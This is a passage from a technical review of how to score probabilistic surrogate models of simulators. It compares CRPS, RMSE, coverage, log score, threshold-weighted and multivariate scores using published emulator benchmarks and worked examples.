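The review tested coverage with 95% regions that had to contain all 15 outputs of a run at once. Every surrogate except the linear model covered too few runs. The full Gaussian process came closest to 95%. A model that adds up many regression trees was furthest away, although its RMSE was not much higher than that of BayesPPR. The linear model was among the least accurate surrogates, but its regions were wide enough to allow for its errors.

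Neither score measures computing time. In a typical fold, the full Gaussian process took 459 seconds to fit and 45 seconds to predict, while BayesPPR took 26 seconds and half a second. If an analysis needs millions of predictions, BayesPPR, the runner-up, may be the only practical choice.

The review's second example used 5,499 runs of a simulation of tin under extreme pressure, which had 11 inputs and returned a curve of the metal's velocity over time. The analysis separated the shape of each curve from the timing of its features and fitted surrogates to each part. BayesPPR had the best RMSE and CRPS on both parts. The full Gaussian process was too slow to include, so this example doesn't show whether BayesPPR would have been more accurate.

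The CRPS ranking changed when the review used the surrogates for calibration, inferring a simulator's unknown inputs from an observed output. For the simulated data, the review picked one set of inputs at random and generated an observation from it. Each surrogate then replaced the simulator while an algorithm searched for inputs that could explain the observation. The search gave a distribution of plausible inputs and, through the surrogate, a predictive distribution for the outputs.

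BayesPPR had the best CRPS for the predicted outputs. The polynomial surrogate, which had barely beaten the linear model in cross-validation, came third. According to the review, the chosen inputs were in a region where all the surrogates were accurate, so the ones with narrower intervals scored better. This is one observation with 15 related outputs, so it can't show whether the narrow intervals were right. Even a surrogate that is overconfident everywhere will score well on a single case where its mean happens to be accurate. When the review scored the inferred inputs instead, BayesPPR was again best on average, but all the surrogates scored similarly.

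### Thirty-two emulators ranked by the CRPS

Rumsey and colleagues ran a much larger comparison than either of these. Their 60 test functions have between 1 and 100 inputs, and some include inputs with no effect, which tests for overfitting. The 40 datasets have between 138 and 22,229 runs and come from fields such as materials science, nuclear physics and climate modelling. The researchers used each emulator's default settings where they could, and they warn that careful tuning could drastically change any method's results.

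This comparison is missing from the table at the start of the section because its main text ranks emulators only by the CRPS and puts RMSE in a supplement. The R package released with it, duqling, records both scores for every fit, so other researchers can check how often the rankings differ. It can also record coverage, interval length and the interval score.

No emulator was best in every scenario, and 26 of the 32 had the lowest CRPS in at least one. The table shows how some of the emulators ranked with 1,000 training runs, with and without noise in the outputs.

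| Emulator | Type | Place without noise | Place with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGASP | Gaussian process | 1 | 7 |
| HETGP | Gaussian process with noise that varies by input | 2 | 9 |
| SVECGP | Approximate Gaussian process | 3 | 11 |
| BPPR | Projection pursuit (the BayesPPR method) | 5 | 1 |
| TBASS | Splines that tolerate outliers | 7 | 3 |
| BASS | Splines | 8 | 4 |
| SVIGP | Approximate Gaussian process | 10 | 2 |

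Without noise, Gaussian processes take the first four places. With noise, emulators that add up simple functions of the inputs, such as BPPR and the splines, move ahead. SVIGP, an approximate Gaussian process that summarises the training runs with a smaller set of points, is the exception among the Gaussian processes and rises from tenth to second.

The ranking with noise may call for caution, because the emulators were trained on noisy outputs but must have been tested on noise-free ones. For 15 of the test functions, a plot shows CRPS values between about 0.03 and 0.10 in the noisy case, on a scale where the function's variance is 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on that scale, so no emulator could average a CRPS below 0.18 if the test outputs included noise.

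An emulator whose samples include the noise gets a CRPS of at least about 0.07 against a noise-free output, even if its mean is perfect. An emulator whose samples represent only its uncertainty about the average can score much lower. This difference could explain some of the leading methods' advantage. Comparing the emulators' RMSEs on the same functions would show whether the leading methods predict better under noise. All of this assumes that the error in the paper's printed CRPS formula is only a misprint.

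Emulators often ranked differently by number of wins than by average rank. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, BPPR had the best CRPS in 0.03% of the test-function scenarios, but its average rank was 6.9 out of 29. SVECGP won 12.5% of the scenarios and had a slightly worse average rank, 7.3. A deep Gaussian process won 12.6% and had an average rank of 10.3. It is designed for functions that change quickly in some regions and slowly in others, and it was the best by a wide margin on several such functions.

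SVECGP led on the real datasets, but it came first less often by median CRPS than by mean CRPS. The table shows the share of folds in which it beat the other fast emulators when ranked by the mean, median or maximum CRPS over the fold's test runs.

| CRPS summary used to pick the winner | SVECGP's share of wins, December 2025 | SVECGP's share of wins, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75% | 57.8% |
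| Median | 63% | 40.8% |
| Maximum | 49% | 41.3% |

In the revised version, SVECGP's share of wins is 17 percentage points lower when the same scores are summarized by their median instead of their mean. The median reflects performance on a typical test run, and the maximum reflects the worst one. SVECGP's lead is therefore less secure on typical and worst-case runs than it is by mean CRPS. Its share of wins by RMSE could also differ.

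The revision also raised the number of emulators from 29 to 32. This probably explains some of the fall between the two versions, because adding emulators can reduce an existing emulator's number of wins but can't increase it.

A win share also doesn't measure how badly an emulator does on the datasets where it isn't best. SVECGP was best on one of the datasets from Sandia National Laboratories' Z machine, the device used for the tin experiment. But on a nuclear dataset with 178 inputs, it came second to last and did worse than the baseline that ignores the inputs. BASS had only the eighth-best average rank in the first version, but it performed reasonably well on all the real datasets. A modeller who can't test several emulators might prefer BASS for that reason.

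Rumsey and colleagues disclose that they helped to develop BASS, BayesPPR and a polynomial emulator in the comparison. Rumsey also co-wrote the review of high-dimensional surrogates, whose first author, Collins, led the development of BayesPPR, so the good results for BayesPPR in the two papers are not independent. The shared code and data make the results easier to check than in most comparisons.

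### Neural emulators of physical systems

*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network that predict how a physical system changes over time. The first makes an ensemble of eight predictions from the same starting state, each with different random noise, and is trained to minimise the ensemble's almost fair CRPS. The second is a generative model trained by flow matching to turn random noise into a prediction through a series of small steps. It works on a compressed version of the system's state, and a separate network converts the result back to full size.

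The two networks each had about 80 million parameters and a training budget of 94 GPU-hours. The researchers tested them on four systems simulated on a grid of 64 by 64 points: swirling flow, rising smoke, two reacting chemicals and a quantum fluid stirred by a laser. Each network received one state of the system and predicted the next four. Coverage error is the average absolute difference between the stated and observed coverage of prediction intervals at levels from 5% to 95%.

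| System | RMSE of the generative model, relative to the ensemble | CRPS of the generative model, relative to the ensemble | Coverage error, ensemble | Coverage error, generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling flow | 22% higher | 48% higher | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Rising smoke | 55% higher | 44% higher | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Reacting chemicals | 18% higher | 2% lower | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Quantum fluid | 14% higher | 13% higher | 0.04 | 0.24 |

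The ensemble had the lower RMSE on all four systems and the lower CRPS on three. On the fourth, the reacting chemicals, its CRPS was slightly higher, at 0.00052 against 0.00051. The published values are rounded to two significant figures, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

The gaps on the two scores can still be very different in size. To see whether the width of the error bars could explain this, we can convert the coverage errors to dispersion ratios. If the errors are normal and every stated standard deviation is $k$ times the right size, the coverage averaged over all interval levels is the probability that the absolute value of one standard normal draw is less than $k$ times that of another. This probability is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan k$. A calibrated model has an average coverage of one half, so for an overconfident model

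$$\text{coverage error} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan k.$$

For the reacting chemicals, the two models' coverage errors of 0.20 and 0.18 both correspond to values of $k$ a little above 0.5. Their error bars are about equally overconfident, and the difference changes the CRPS by less than 2%, which can't explain why the generative model is 18% worse on RMSE but about the same on the CRPS. More likely, the generative model makes a few large errors, which raise RMSE more than the CRPS, or its error bars track the size of its errors more closely.

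The quantum fluid shows the opposite pattern, with similar gaps between the models on RMSE and the CRPS but very different coverage. The coverage errors correspond to $k$ of about 0.9 for the ensemble and 0.45 for the generative model. With $k = 0.45$, 95% intervals would contain only about 62% of the true values. According to the formula for normal errors, this overconfidence should make the generative model's CRPS about 10% higher. Combined with its 14% higher RMSE, that would give a CRPS gap of about 25%, but the actual gap was 13%, so something must have offset the effect of overconfidence. Because the CRPS gap was no larger than the RMSE gap, comparing the two would not reveal that the generative model's error bars are about half as wide as they should be.

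For the swirling flow, both models' RMSEs were about 0.0002, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the field. The generative model's slightly better coverage is also unreliable, because coverage on this system varied more than any other result when the researchers retrained the networks with new random seeds or new data. The overall conclusions still held after retraining.

The researchers then fed each network's predictions back into it to forecast 100 steps ahead. The two models remained about equally accurate, but the coverage of both usually got worse with time. The ensemble's advantage in coverage became more consistent across the four systems.

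Other experiments changed coverage while leaving accuracy almost the same. The generative model produces each sample in 50 small steps, which takes about 650 to 700 milliseconds, compared with 15 for the ensemble. Using fewer steps made it faster with little change in RMSE, but sometimes reduced its coverage. Running it on the full-size state instead of the compressed one gave it about the same coverage as the ensemble without making it less accurate. This suggests that the compression, rather than flow matching itself, caused most of its overconfidence.

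Training the ensemble on the CRPS did not guarantee good coverage either. In some training runs, the validation loss kept falling while the coverage got worse. The researchers suspected that the network was drifting towards minimising absolute error, as it would if its eight predictions were nearly the same. They therefore saved several versions of the network during training and chose the one with the best interval score, averaged over several levels, instead of the one with the lowest loss. This gave coverage that was as good or better.

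## What the CRPS misses and which checks supply it

A surrogate's average CRPS doesn't show what is wrong with its predictions. It penalizes error bars of the wrong width only mildly and hardly responds to rare extreme outputs. It also scores each output separately, so it can't detect a wrong relationship between outputs. Other scores and checks can detect these problems, but each has its own weakness.

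### Finding out what is wrong

The ECMWF memorandum lists several causes of a high CRPS. The error bars may be too wide or too narrow, and the predictions may be biased, or inaccurate without bias. An ensemble may occasionally contain one sample that is far off. The RMSE and the average error of the mean show whether the problem is in the mean, and coverage shows whether it is in the spread.

Checking coverage at more than one level helps. In an earlier example, a surrogate's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the half of the inputs near the training runs and 1.5 on the other half. Its predictive standard deviation was 1.118 everywhere, which gives the right average variance.

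| Stated interval | Coverage near the training runs | Coverage far from them | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| 95% | 100% | 86% | 93% |

Across all test runs, the 95% intervals look almost right, but the 50% intervals contain far too many outputs. When low-level intervals contain too many outputs and high-level intervals too few, the actual errors have heavier tails than the stated distribution. Splitting the test runs by their distance from the training runs shows why.

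Coverage is noisy on small test sets. With 100 independent test runs, the coverage of correct 95% intervals has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 91% would be only weak evidence of overconfidence.

A histogram can check all the levels at once. For each test run, the modeller computes $F(y)$, the probability that the surrogate gave to an output no larger than the true one. This value is called the probability integral transform. If the surrogate is calibrated, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the histogram is flat. For an ensemble, the modeller uses the rank of the true output among the samples instead. According to Pic and colleagues, a U shape means that the error bars are too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a slope means that the predictions are biased. If the errors are normal and the error bars are half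 as wide as they should be, 52% of the values fall in the lowest and highest tenths of the range, instead of 20%.

A surrogate that ignores its inputs and always returns the overall distribution of the outputs also has a flat histogram, so a flat histogram is not enough. Pic and colleagues note that the histogram should also be flat within each kind of forecast situation. For a surrogate, that could mean plotting a separate histogram for each region of the input space, but each histogram would then contain fewer test runs.

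### Splitting the CRPS into parts

The average CRPS itself can be split into three parts:

$$\text{average CRPS} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The uncertainty part is the score of a baseline that always predicts the distribution of the test outputs, so it measures how hard the problem is. Miscalibration and discrimination (also called resolution) are calculated by recalibrating the surrogate, which means replacing each predictive distribution with the distribution of the outputs that occur when the surrogate makes that prediction. Miscalibration is how much this improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated surrogate scores than the baseline.

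Suppose the outputs are normal with standard deviation 1, and a surrogate's errors are normal with standard deviation 0.5, but its predicted standard deviation is 0.25. The baseline scores 0.564, the surrogate scores 0.305, and the recalibrated surrogate would score 0.282. The miscalibration part is 0.023 and the discrimination part is 0.282. Recalibration would lower the surrogate's score by only 8%, because most of the score comes from the size of its errors.

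Recalibration is difficult in practice because a Gaussian process predicts a different distribution at almost every input. Each prediction then has only one test output, so the recalibrated forecast would put all its probability on that output, and the whole CRPS would count as miscalibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a constraint that prevents this. If one predictive distribution is higher than another at every quantile, its recalibrated version must be at least as high as the other's at every quantile.

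The paper compares this method with four older ones on a 52-member ensemble forecast of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport. The forecast had an average CRPS of 0.75 and an uncertainty component of 1.21.

| Method of recalibration | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Only identical forecasts grouped together | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Ordering constraint on whole distributions | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Each quantile separately | 0.18 | 0.64 |
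| Each threshold separately | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach's method for ensembles | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The share of the score due to miscalibration ranges from 11% to 45% across the methods, excluding the first, which is useless here. The parts of two surrogates' scores are comparable only if the same method produced them. Hersbach's method can also give a negative discrimination part, which is hard to interpret.

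The ordering constraint has no effect on two Gaussian process predictions with different standard deviations, because their normal distributions always cross and neither is higher at every quantile. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut off the distributions outside an interval that contains all the test outputs, and widen the interval until the cut changes the average CRPS by less than a thousandth. This makes more pairs comparable, because many crossings lie in the far tails.

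### Wrong spread and the log score

In the example above, the 95% intervals would contain only 67% of the outputs, yet the miscalibration part was small. The log score, $-\ln f(y)$, where $f$ is the surrogate's predictive density, reacts much more strongly. For a normal distribution it is

$$\ln s + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi.$$

The average of $(y-m)^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so a surrogate with $s = k\sigma$ exceeds the best possible average by

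$$\ln k + \frac{1}{2k^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

This excess is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. The table compares it with the increase in the CRPS, which comes from $g(k)$.

| Dispersion ratio $k$ | Coverage of 95% intervals | Increase in CRPS | Excess log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 32% | 47.20 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 21% | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 8% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
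| 2 | over 99.9% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100% | 83% | 0.92 |

As the error bars shrink towards zero, the increase in the CRPS never exceeds 41%, but the excess log score grows without limit.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS favours narrow error bars over wide ones for distributions of any shape, not just the normal distributions compared earlier. If one forecast multiplies the scale of the true output distribution by a factor and another divides it by the same factor, the narrower one always has the better expected CRPS. The log score favours the wider one for most of the families they examined, including the normal.

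They found the same pattern in real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the CRPS, and those with narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high on the CRPS. One forecaster rose from sixth place on the log score to second on the CRPS, and another fell from fourth to eighth.

Du has a more basic objection to the CRPS. For a given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the output falls at the median, even if the forecast gave almost no probability to values there. The earlier mixture of two normal distributions, centred on 8 and 12 with standard deviations of 0.5, is an example. Its CRPS is 0.86 if the true output is 10, which is very unlikely under the forecast, and 1.06 if the output is 12, one of the two most likely values. The log score is 8.2 at 10 and 0.9 at 12, so it favours the more probable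 output.

If one surrogate's average log score is 0.69 nats lower than another's, it gave the true outputs twice the density in geometric mean. A ranking by log score, unlike one by CRPS, doesn't depend on whether the modeller scores an output or its logarithm, because the change of scale adds the same amount to every surrogate's log score.

The main defence of the CRPS, as already mentioned, is that a single bad prediction can't dominate it as easily as it can the log score. The difference can be extreme for noise-free simulators. Suppose a surrogate for such a simulator predicts a standard deviation of 0.001 at one test input, and its mean is off by 0.1. The CRPS there is just under 0.1, but the log score is nearly 5,000. In a test set of 1,000 runs, this one run would add 5 nats to the average log score, which is more than the average would rise if the error bars at every input were half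 the right width.

The log score can be infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares several forecasts of solar flares and reports an infinite average log score for one of them. With a yes-or-no event, this happens only if the forecast gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs. That is a real mistake, but an infinite average doesn't show how good the other predictions in the average were.

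A modeller can keep the log score finite by giving every surrogate a small minimum standard deviation before scoring. The score remains proper because it is the log score of slightly wider distributions, but the results may depend on the minimum. It is safer to report the log score beside the CRPS and inspect the runs that contribute most to the log score.

### Rare extremes

Suppose an output follows a standard normal distribution, and a surrogate matches that distribution below the 99th percentile, 2.33, but puts the remaining 1% of probability at 2.33. Its expected CRPS is higher than the correct surrogate's by the integral of $(1-G(z))^2$ above 2.33, where $G$ is the standard normal CDF. This is about 0.00002, or 0.003% of the total. An engineer would learn almost nothing from the CRPS about how well the surrogate predicts the worst 1% of loads.

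The threshold-weighted CRPS concentrates on the values that matter:

$$\text{CRPS}_w(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The weight $w(z)$ is often 1 above a limit $t$ and 0 below it. With a limit of 12, the surrogate with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 gets a weighted score of 0.014 when the true output is 11, compared with an ordinary CRPS of 0.66. When the true output is 15, the weighted score is 2.69, compared with 3.88. The weighting therefore removes nearly all of the penalty for ordinary outputs and keeps most of the penalty for missing an extreme one.

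The ordinary CRPS becomes an improper score when it is computed on only the test runs that turned out to be extreme. Suppose a load is 0 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05. One surrogate predicts exactly these probabilities and another always predicts 100. The table gives their average scores, with a limit of 50 for the weighted CRPS.

| Score | Correct surrogate | Surrogate that always predicts 100 |
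|---|---|---|
| CRPS on the extreme runs only | 90.25 | 0 |
| CRPS on all runs | 4.75 | 95 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS on all runs | 2.38 | 47.5 |

If the modeller keeps only the test runs with extreme outputs, a surrogate that always predicts an extreme gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues describe this problem with outcome-dependent weights. The weighted CRPS avoids it because its weight depends on the threshold $z$, not on the true output. Every run still counts, so a false alarm worsens the score. Selecting test runs by their inputs is legitimate because the modeller can do it before knowing the outputs.

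The threshold-weighted CRPS can also help choose which data to collect next. Friedli, Gautier and colleagues (2025), in *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space*, fit a Gaussian process and want it to be accurate where the output exceeds a limit. They can't score a candidate before observing its output, so they compute its expected score under the surrogate's predictive distribution $F$, which is the integral of $w(z)F(z)(1-F(z))$. The simplest rule picks the candidate with the highest expected score. A slower rule picks the one that should most reduce the average expected score over all candidates.

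The candidates were light-sensitive molecules, but the same rules would work for simulator runs. A fifth of the 392 molecules in the data exceeded the limit. Each trial began with 30 molecules, added up to 50 more and tested the Gaussian process on 100 others. The simple rule with a weight of 1 above the limit lowered the median threshold-weighted CRPS by about 25% compared with random choices. In a synthetic version of the data with known true values, this rule mostly chose molecules above the limit, and the resulting model missed more of the test molecules that exceeded it than models from the other new rules did. Weighting the region around the limit instead led to choices on both sides of it and fewer misses.

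These rules rely on the surrogate's own error bars. If a Gaussian process is overconfident in some region, its expected scores there will be low, and the rules will tend to avoid the runs that would reveal the mistake.

The weighted score also remains weak far out in the tail. In the example with the 99th percentile, using only thresholds above 2.33 raises the penalty for ruling out the extremes from 0.003% of the score to only 0.5%. The penalty stays small because the stated and true probabilities are both small there, and squaring the gap between them makes it much smaller. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that this weakness is general. For any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best. The only real remedy is more test runs near the limit, with inputs chosen in advance.

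### Several outputs together

The ECMWF memorandum shows that scoring each output separately can miss how the outputs vary together. Its example is an artificial ten-day forecast of a river's flow with eleven ensemble members, which disagree about the day of the peak but agree fairly well on the total flow. A second forecast has the same eleven values on each day, but sorted so that one member is always the lowest and another always the highest. The two forecasts have the same CRPS on each day, between 15 and 45 m³/s depending on the day. For the sum of the ten daily flows, however, the first forecast has a CRPS of 127 m³/s and the second 438 m³/s.

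The sorted forecast incorrectly implies that the total could be anywhere from very low to very high and that the timing of the peak is nearly certain. A reservoir operator who used it would therefore prepare for the wrong problem.

Scoring a sum is a good check when the modeller knows which sum matters. The memorandum recommends also scoring other summaries, such as the variance of the flow over the period, on which the original ensemble again scored much better. However, a good score on one summary does not show that the others are right, since a surrogate can predict the total correctly but get the peak wrong.

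The energy score covers the whole set of outputs at once. It is the distance form of the CRPS with vectors in place of numbers:

$$\text{ES}(F, \mathbf{y}) = E\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{y}\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}E\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. A two-day river makes the calculation easy. Suppose the true flows are 100 and then 20. The first forecast has two members, (100, 20) and (20, 100), and the second has (20, 20) and (100, 100).

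| Score | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS on each day | 20 | 20 |
| CRPS of the two-day total | 0 | 40 |
| Energy score | 28.3 | 51.7 |

In the first forecast, one member is exactly right and the other is 113.1 away from the truth, so the average distance to the truth is 56.6. Half the average distance between members is 28.3, and subtracting it gives a score of 28.3. In the second forecast, both members are 80 away from the truth, and subtracting the same 28.3 gives a score of 51.7.

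The energy score is strictly proper, but it isn't very sensitive to the dependence between outputs. Pic and colleagues cite studies that found it more sensitive to errors in the mean than in the variance or dependence, and less effective at distinguishing forecasts as the number of outputs grows. For example, if two standard normal outputs have a correlation of 0.9, a surrogate that treats them as independent has an expected energy score only about 4% higher than the correct surrogate's.

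The variogram score measures the dependence more directly, by comparing the predicted average gap between each pair of outputs with the actual gap. In the two-day example, the true gap is 80, and the first forecast predicts 80 while the second predicts 0. But the score can't detect a bias shared by all the outputs, since adding 50 to every predicted flow leaves the gaps unchanged.

The joint log score is minus the logarithm of the density that the surrogate gave to the whole vector of true outputs. For a joint normal distribution with mean vector $\mathbf{m}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

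$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\ln\det\Sigma + (\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}) + d\ln 2\pi\Big],$$

where $d$ is the number of outputs. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate that assumes independence scores 0.83 nats worse than the correct one, which is about the same penalty as for halving the error bars of a single output.

The drawback is that the surrogate must supply a joint density. The covariance matrix of an ensemble with no more members than outputs has a determinant of zero, so the formula fails. Even with an invertible matrix, an error in one direction where the predicted variance is close to zero can dominate the result, as it can with a single output.

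Such broader scores can rank emulators in the opposite order from RMSE. *Tensor-Variate Gaussian Process Regression for Efficient Emulation of Complex Systems* (Semochkina, Jackson and Woods, 2025) compares two emulators of an influenza simulator that returns the number of infected people in 15 communities at 150 times. One emulator modelled the correlations across space and time but used the same predictive variance at every place and time. The other gave each place and time its own variance but treated the outputs as independent. With 50 training runs, the first had a much lower RMSE on the logarithm of the infections (0.63 against 1.08) but a far worse entropy score, which depends on the stated variances as well as the means.

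The same reversal occurred with a simulator of a pollutant spill, where the first emulator's RMSE was less than half the second's but its entropy score was worse. Semochkina and colleagues attribute the first emulator's worse entropy scores to its constant variance. An emulator that combined its correlations with variances that change over space and time might beat both, but this would not have been apparent from RMSE or the entropy score alone.

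### Matching scores to uses

The right score depends on which part of the surrogate's prediction an analysis uses.

| Use of the surrogate | What the analysis takes from it | Main score | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis with the mean | Mean | RMSE | The largest errors |
| Optimisation guided by uncertainty | Mean and standard deviation at each input | CRPS and log score | Coverage near the best designs |
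| Failure probabilities | Probability of passing a limit | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Brier score at the limit |
| Fitting the simulator's inputs to measurements | Joint density of the outputs | Joint log score | Coverage of joint regions |

Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. If it uses only the surrogate's mean, the error bars don't affect the result, and RMSE directly limits how wrong the result can be. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and one input accounts for 25% of the variance, so the average output as a function of that input has a standard deviation of 0.5. Replacing the simulator with a surrogate whose RMSE is 0.05 can change this standard deviation by at most 0.05, because averaging over the other inputs can't increase the error. The estimated variance due to that input is therefore between about 0.20 and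 0.30. This bound holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as those in the analysis.

In optimisation, the surrogate is used to choose which design to simulate next. Suppose the goal is to minimise an output, the lowest value so far is 10, and the surrogate predicts 11 for a new design. If the correct standard deviation is 1, the design has a 16% chance of beating the best one. If the surrogate's standard deviation is 0.5, the chance appears to be 2%, and the search may never try the design. A standard deviation of 2 would give 31%, which might waste a run but wouldn't rule out a good design. The log score suits this use better than the CRPS because it penalises overconfidence more heavily. A good average on either score can still hide a problem near the best designs, so the modeller should check coverage there separately.

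A failure probability depends even more on the spread. If the predicted load is 10, the correct standard deviation is 2 and the limit is 14, the chance of failure is 2.3%. A surrogate with a standard deviation of 1 gives a chance of 0.003%, about 700 times too low, although this mistake raises the ordinary expected CRPS by only 8%. If failure depends on the highest value anywhere on a part, the relationships between outputs matter as well. *Model selection based on validation criteria for Gaussian process regression* considers an industrial part whose quality depends on the highest concentration of certain chemicals in it. Modellers usually choose the covariance function by how well the mean predicts, but the paper found that they also need to check the variances, the covariances and the whole predictive distribution to get reliable uncertainty. It then estimated the maximum from random draws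 of the entire concentration field.

Fitting a simulator's unknown inputs to measurements uses the surrogate's joint density over the outputs. For each candidate set of inputs, the analysis computes how probable the measurements are under the surrogate's distribution plus measurement noise. Suppose the errors in ten outputs always move together, and at the correct inputs all ten are one standard deviation off. This should count as one modest miss, making the correct inputs look about 1.6 times less plausible than a perfect match. If the surrogate treats the errors as independent, they count as ten misses, and the correct inputs look about 150 times less plausible. The joint log score penalizes this mistake, but the average CRPS over the ten outputs is the same whether or not the surrogate captures the correlation. The modeller should add the measurement noise to both the surrogate's distribution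 and the test outputs before scoring, to match the analysis. This also makes a near-infinite log score much less likely.
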